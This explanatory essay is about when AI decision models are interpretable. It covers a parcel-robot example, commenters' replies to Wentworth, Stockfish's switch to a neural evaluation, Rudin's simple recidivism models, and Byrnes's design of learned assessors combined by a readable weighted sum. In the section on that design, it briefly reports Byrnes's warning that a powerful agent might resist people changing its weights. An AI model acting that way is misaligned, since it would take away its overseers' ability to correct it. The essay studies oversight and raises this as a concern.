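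Wrong names are worse than random ones. Suppose somebody swaps the labels "progress" and "clearance". The robot still crosses the atrium, but its display now shows the atrium leading by 1.8 on progress. A visitor would wrongly conclude that the robot chose the atrium because it was quicker, and couldn't detect the error by checking the arithmetic, which is still correct.

### What the replies add

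Ash Gray, one of several readers who posted objections under Wentworth's essay, separated the question of how a model's parts produce its output from the question of who makes sure that the labels correspond to real things. Gray thought that simple structured models clearly do better on the first question but may be no better than networks on the second.

Another commenter answered that engineers settle the second question when they build the model, because they choose the concept and define how it connects to the inputs. This works well for the parcel robot if a formula computes clearance, because an engineer who finds only "x₂" in the program can read the formula and restore the name in minutes. Wentworth replied that variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they are supposed to represent, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind. The ankle-height scanner that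 misses table tops is an example. But Wentworth agreed that the problem is much worse in systems that learn their own structure. If a neural network supplies the clearance score, there is no such formula to read, and the engineer has to rely on the tests for leakage and accuracy described earlier.

Alex Khripin described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. It isn't reliable, but anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in autumn, and Khripin counts that as interpretability. Wentworth would call the detector uninterpretable, because people who take its output to mean "tree" will be misled. They differ because Khripin has in mind a reader who understands the rule, and Wentworth one who sees only the name. A builder needs someone who understands the rule to find the scanner's blind spot, but should assume that most porters and visitors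 will see only the name.

James Payor argued that a fixed structure leaves less to inspect. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a known method of reasoning on a huge diagram of causes, that would be great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. A designer who builds the system that way already has this knowledge. Wentworth partly accepted the argument, but objected that the fair comparison is between the network and the diagram alone, and both are circuits with a fixed layout.

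The example of the parcel robot with random names supports Payor. The robot's scores run from 0 to 1 and x₃ has a weight of 2, so x₃ can never shift a comparison between two routes by more than 2 points. Raising a route's score on any factor can never make the robot less likely to take it. An engineer can prove both statements without knowing what the factors mean, and both hold even in untested situations. A typical neural network has no such guarantees. But if neural networks produce the scores, the guarantees cover only the final sum, and almost anything could happen inside the networks.

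Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with the main point but thought Wentworth's title overstated it. A structured model may have far fewer unlabelled parameters than a network that does the same job. If the model has five and the network has 5,000, the model is more interpretable. If they have a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice.

The more factors the robot has, the longer it takes to restore their names. Suppose it takes half an hour to work out what one factor measures by moving chairs, wetting floors and watching the score. Three factors would then take an hour and a half, and five thousand would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, even if every test gave a clear answer. So step 4 of Wentworth's argument holds for each quantity separately, but not for whole models of different sizes.

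### Whether readable models can grow

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful. Byrnes called this an exaggeration, since a readable program that recognises handwritten characters is useful. He suggested instead that any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

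*All of xuan's Comments + Replies* records counterexamples from Tan Zhi Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming. The Unity game engine models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models light, and GLEAMviz models the spread of diseases. Each may be too complex for one person to understand, but Xuan considers them far more interpretable and useful than learned networks. People designed them and can keep improving them as they learn more. The hard part is getting a machine to write such models, which was barely possible in 2022. Xuan also distinguished structural interpretability from whether the variables have informative names, and expected language models to help with the names.

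Byrnes doubted that either kind of interpretability would still be possible at the necessary scale. A model of the whole world would have to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to the kind of maths problem where a particular inequality is worth trying, and might be a billion times more complicated than a program for handwritten characters. Nobody knows how to label a great physicist's hunches in English. Byrnes agreed that structured models would be easier to read than networks, but thought Xuan's comparison missed the worry that people might be unable to read either.

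Xuan's examples show that a large model can be readable. Programmers understand a game engine by dividing it into parts that they can test separately, and a company could build a delivery robot with hundreds of factors in the same way. But all three programs cover fields whose rules people had largely worked out before they wrote the code, so they don't show that anyone could write down the rest of what people know. Language models have since learned to write long programs with sensible variable names, which removes part of the obstacle that Xuan described. The names still need testing, because a language model that calls a variable "clearance" can make McDermott's mistake as easily as a programmer can.

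### A readable sum over learned judgements

Byrnes has also proposed a design for a future AI that learns roughly as a brain does, in which only the last step is readable. One learned part of the agent generates "thoughts", which include plans. Learned assessors then each predict one thing about a thought, such as whether it will satisfy the agent's curiosity, help people or follow social norms. A fixed function written by programmers combines these predictions into an overall value, and the agent pursues the thoughts that score well. Byrnes says the function could be as simple as a weighted average.

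Suppose a more advanced parcel robot has two assessors, one for deliveries with a weight of 6 and one for norms with a weight of 4. It is considering a shortcut through a staff office at night.

| Plan | Deliveries | Norms | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the office | 0.7 → 4.2 | 0.9 → 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Around the office | 0.5 → 3.0 | 0.95 → 3.8 | 6.8 |

An operator can see from the readable part which of the agent's drives made a plan attractive, even when nobody can understand the plan. Byrnes's example is a way of thinking that helps with brainstorming, which helps with proving theorems, which helps with fixing code, and so on through many more steps.

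The operator can also use the readable part to control the agent. Changing the weights to 1 and 9 would immediately send the robot around the office, because that route would then score 9.05 against 8.8. An ordinary learning agent changes its behaviour only gradually after its rewards change. After a change of weights, the assessors' forecasts may become less accurate, as component values do when the agent's behaviour changes.

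The table doesn't show what the plan involves or why the short cut scored 0.9 for norms. If the robot learned about norms from people's complaints, the assessor may be predicting complaints, and nobody complains at night because the office is empty. If the accurate score is 0.4, the short cut's total should be 5.8, and the robot should go around. Byrnes calls the arrangement "ersatz interpretability", meaning a poor imitation, because people can use it to answer only the questions that the designers chose in advance.

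The assessors can also miss things that the rest of the agent has learned. Byrnes compares this to how someone who has never tried cocaine can know that it causes intense feelings without craving it. Similarly, the robot's model of the building might include the fact that the office is private, but the norms assessor, which learns from direct experience, might give that fact no weight. Byrnes leaves open whether the assessors of a very powerful agent would be reliable, and warns that such an agent might try to stop people from changing its weights.

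Without its labels, this robot would be much harder to use than the original. An engineer can recover the name "clearance" from its formula, but an operator without the names of the two assessors would have only two neural network outputs about a plan that nobody can read. The design therefore depends heavily on the names of learned factors, which are the hardest kind to check.

### What readability costs in performance

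In chess, relying on readable factors meant considerably weaker play. Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with hand-written terms for material, mobility, king safety, passed pawns and so on, and could print them as a table. In August 2020 its developers added a neural network that could evaluate positions instead. In 60,000 test games against the hand-written version, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543. It scored 63% of the available points, a lead of about 93 Elo.

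This comparison is a much better measure of the playing strength lost by relying on hand-written terms than the 27 points reported for version 16.1, because the developers changed little except the evaluation. Version 12, released in September 2020, was the first official release with the network. It kept the hand-written terms for some lopsided positions, where speed mattered more than precision, but they were little used by the time version 16.1 removed them in February 2024.

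Each of the network's inputs had a precise name, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4", and the program computed its value exactly from the board. The weights were public too, but there were more than 10 million of them, spread over several layers, so nobody could use the names and weights to understand how the network reached its evaluations.

The old evaluation wasn't fully readable either. It had grown far beyond Shannon's short formula, and the penalty for an exposed king rose with the square of the danger, so the factors behind that penalty didn't simply add up. The engine using it was already much stronger than any human player. The extra 93 points mattered to developers competing with other engines, but were of little use to a coach showing a pupil why a position was bad.

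Rudin's evidence comes from problems where the data are meaningful facts, such as criminal records or medical histories. Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones on these problems, so the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. Rudin and colleagues produced a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid matched COMPAS's accuracy with a weighted sum of only two factors, age and number of previous convictions.

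Rudin's explanation is that many different models often fit such data almost equally well, and a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, link this to how unpredictable the outcomes are. COMPAS and the two-factor sum were each right only about two-thirds of the time. Future arrests depend on many things that no file contains, so a complicated model can gain little accuracy over a simple one. A chess position, by contrast, contains almost everything that decides the result under perfect play, so a network can keep learning patterns that a short list of factors misses.

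Designers can't avoid this trade-off just by training a neural network to be more readable. One method is to add a penalty that favours networks with few active connections. According to *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology, things will just look like a mess*, a light penalty changes almost nothing, while one strong enough to be useful makes training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The essay adds that a careful designer might find a setting in between.

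The parcel robot has both kinds of problem. Choosing among three routes from their scores resembles Rudin's cases, because nobody knows exactly what the people in the corridor will do next. Spotting from camera images that somebody is about to step sideways is more like the task of the bird classifier that did much worse when it could use only its named factors. A designer could therefore use a network to produce the scores and a sum to choose the route, and then measure any loss in performance. To do this, the designer would run the robot and an unrestricted neural agent on the same simulated month of deliveries, and compare how many parcels arrive late and how many people have to step aside. If the readable robot delivers two more parcels late each week, the manager can decide whether a record that people can check is worth those late deliveries.

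### A checklist for names, weights, size and structure

A builder can check these four parts separately, because an agent that fails on one may still be useful for some purposes.

| Part | Question | Evidence to ask for | What fails without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Does each score measure what its name implies, including in unfamiliar places? | The formula, or a test that changes the surroundings and records the score | Giving true reasons and noticing bad scores |
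| Weights | Does the agent itself multiply by these numbers, and over what ranges? | The program and a log of past decisions, not a surrogate's weights or a language model's report | Changing the agent's behaviour by editing a weight |
| Size | Can the intended reader work through one decision in the time available? | A timed test with people who will do the job | Checking by hand and giving short explanations |
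| Structure | Does the highest total always decide, and what happens before and after the sum? | A list of veto rules, combined terms, searches and networks that affect the choice | Guarantees that hold in every situation |

Applied to the agents discussed above, the checklist gives the following results.

| Agent | Names | Weights | Size | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parcel robot with formulas for its factors | Pass, once tested | Pass | Pass | Pass |
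| The same robot with random names | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Deep Blue | Pass | Pass | Fail | Partial, because a search follows the sum |
| Stockfish's first network | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weighted sum fitted to a Ms. Pac-Man agent | Fail | Fail, because the agent doesn't use them | Pass | Fail |
| Byrnes's design | Unknown | Pass | Pass for the sum only | Pass for the last step only |

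How much a failure matters depends on the reader. An auditor who only has to confirm that the robot followed its published weights could do so even if the factors had random names, but a visitor who wants to know why a parcel came late needs meaningful names.
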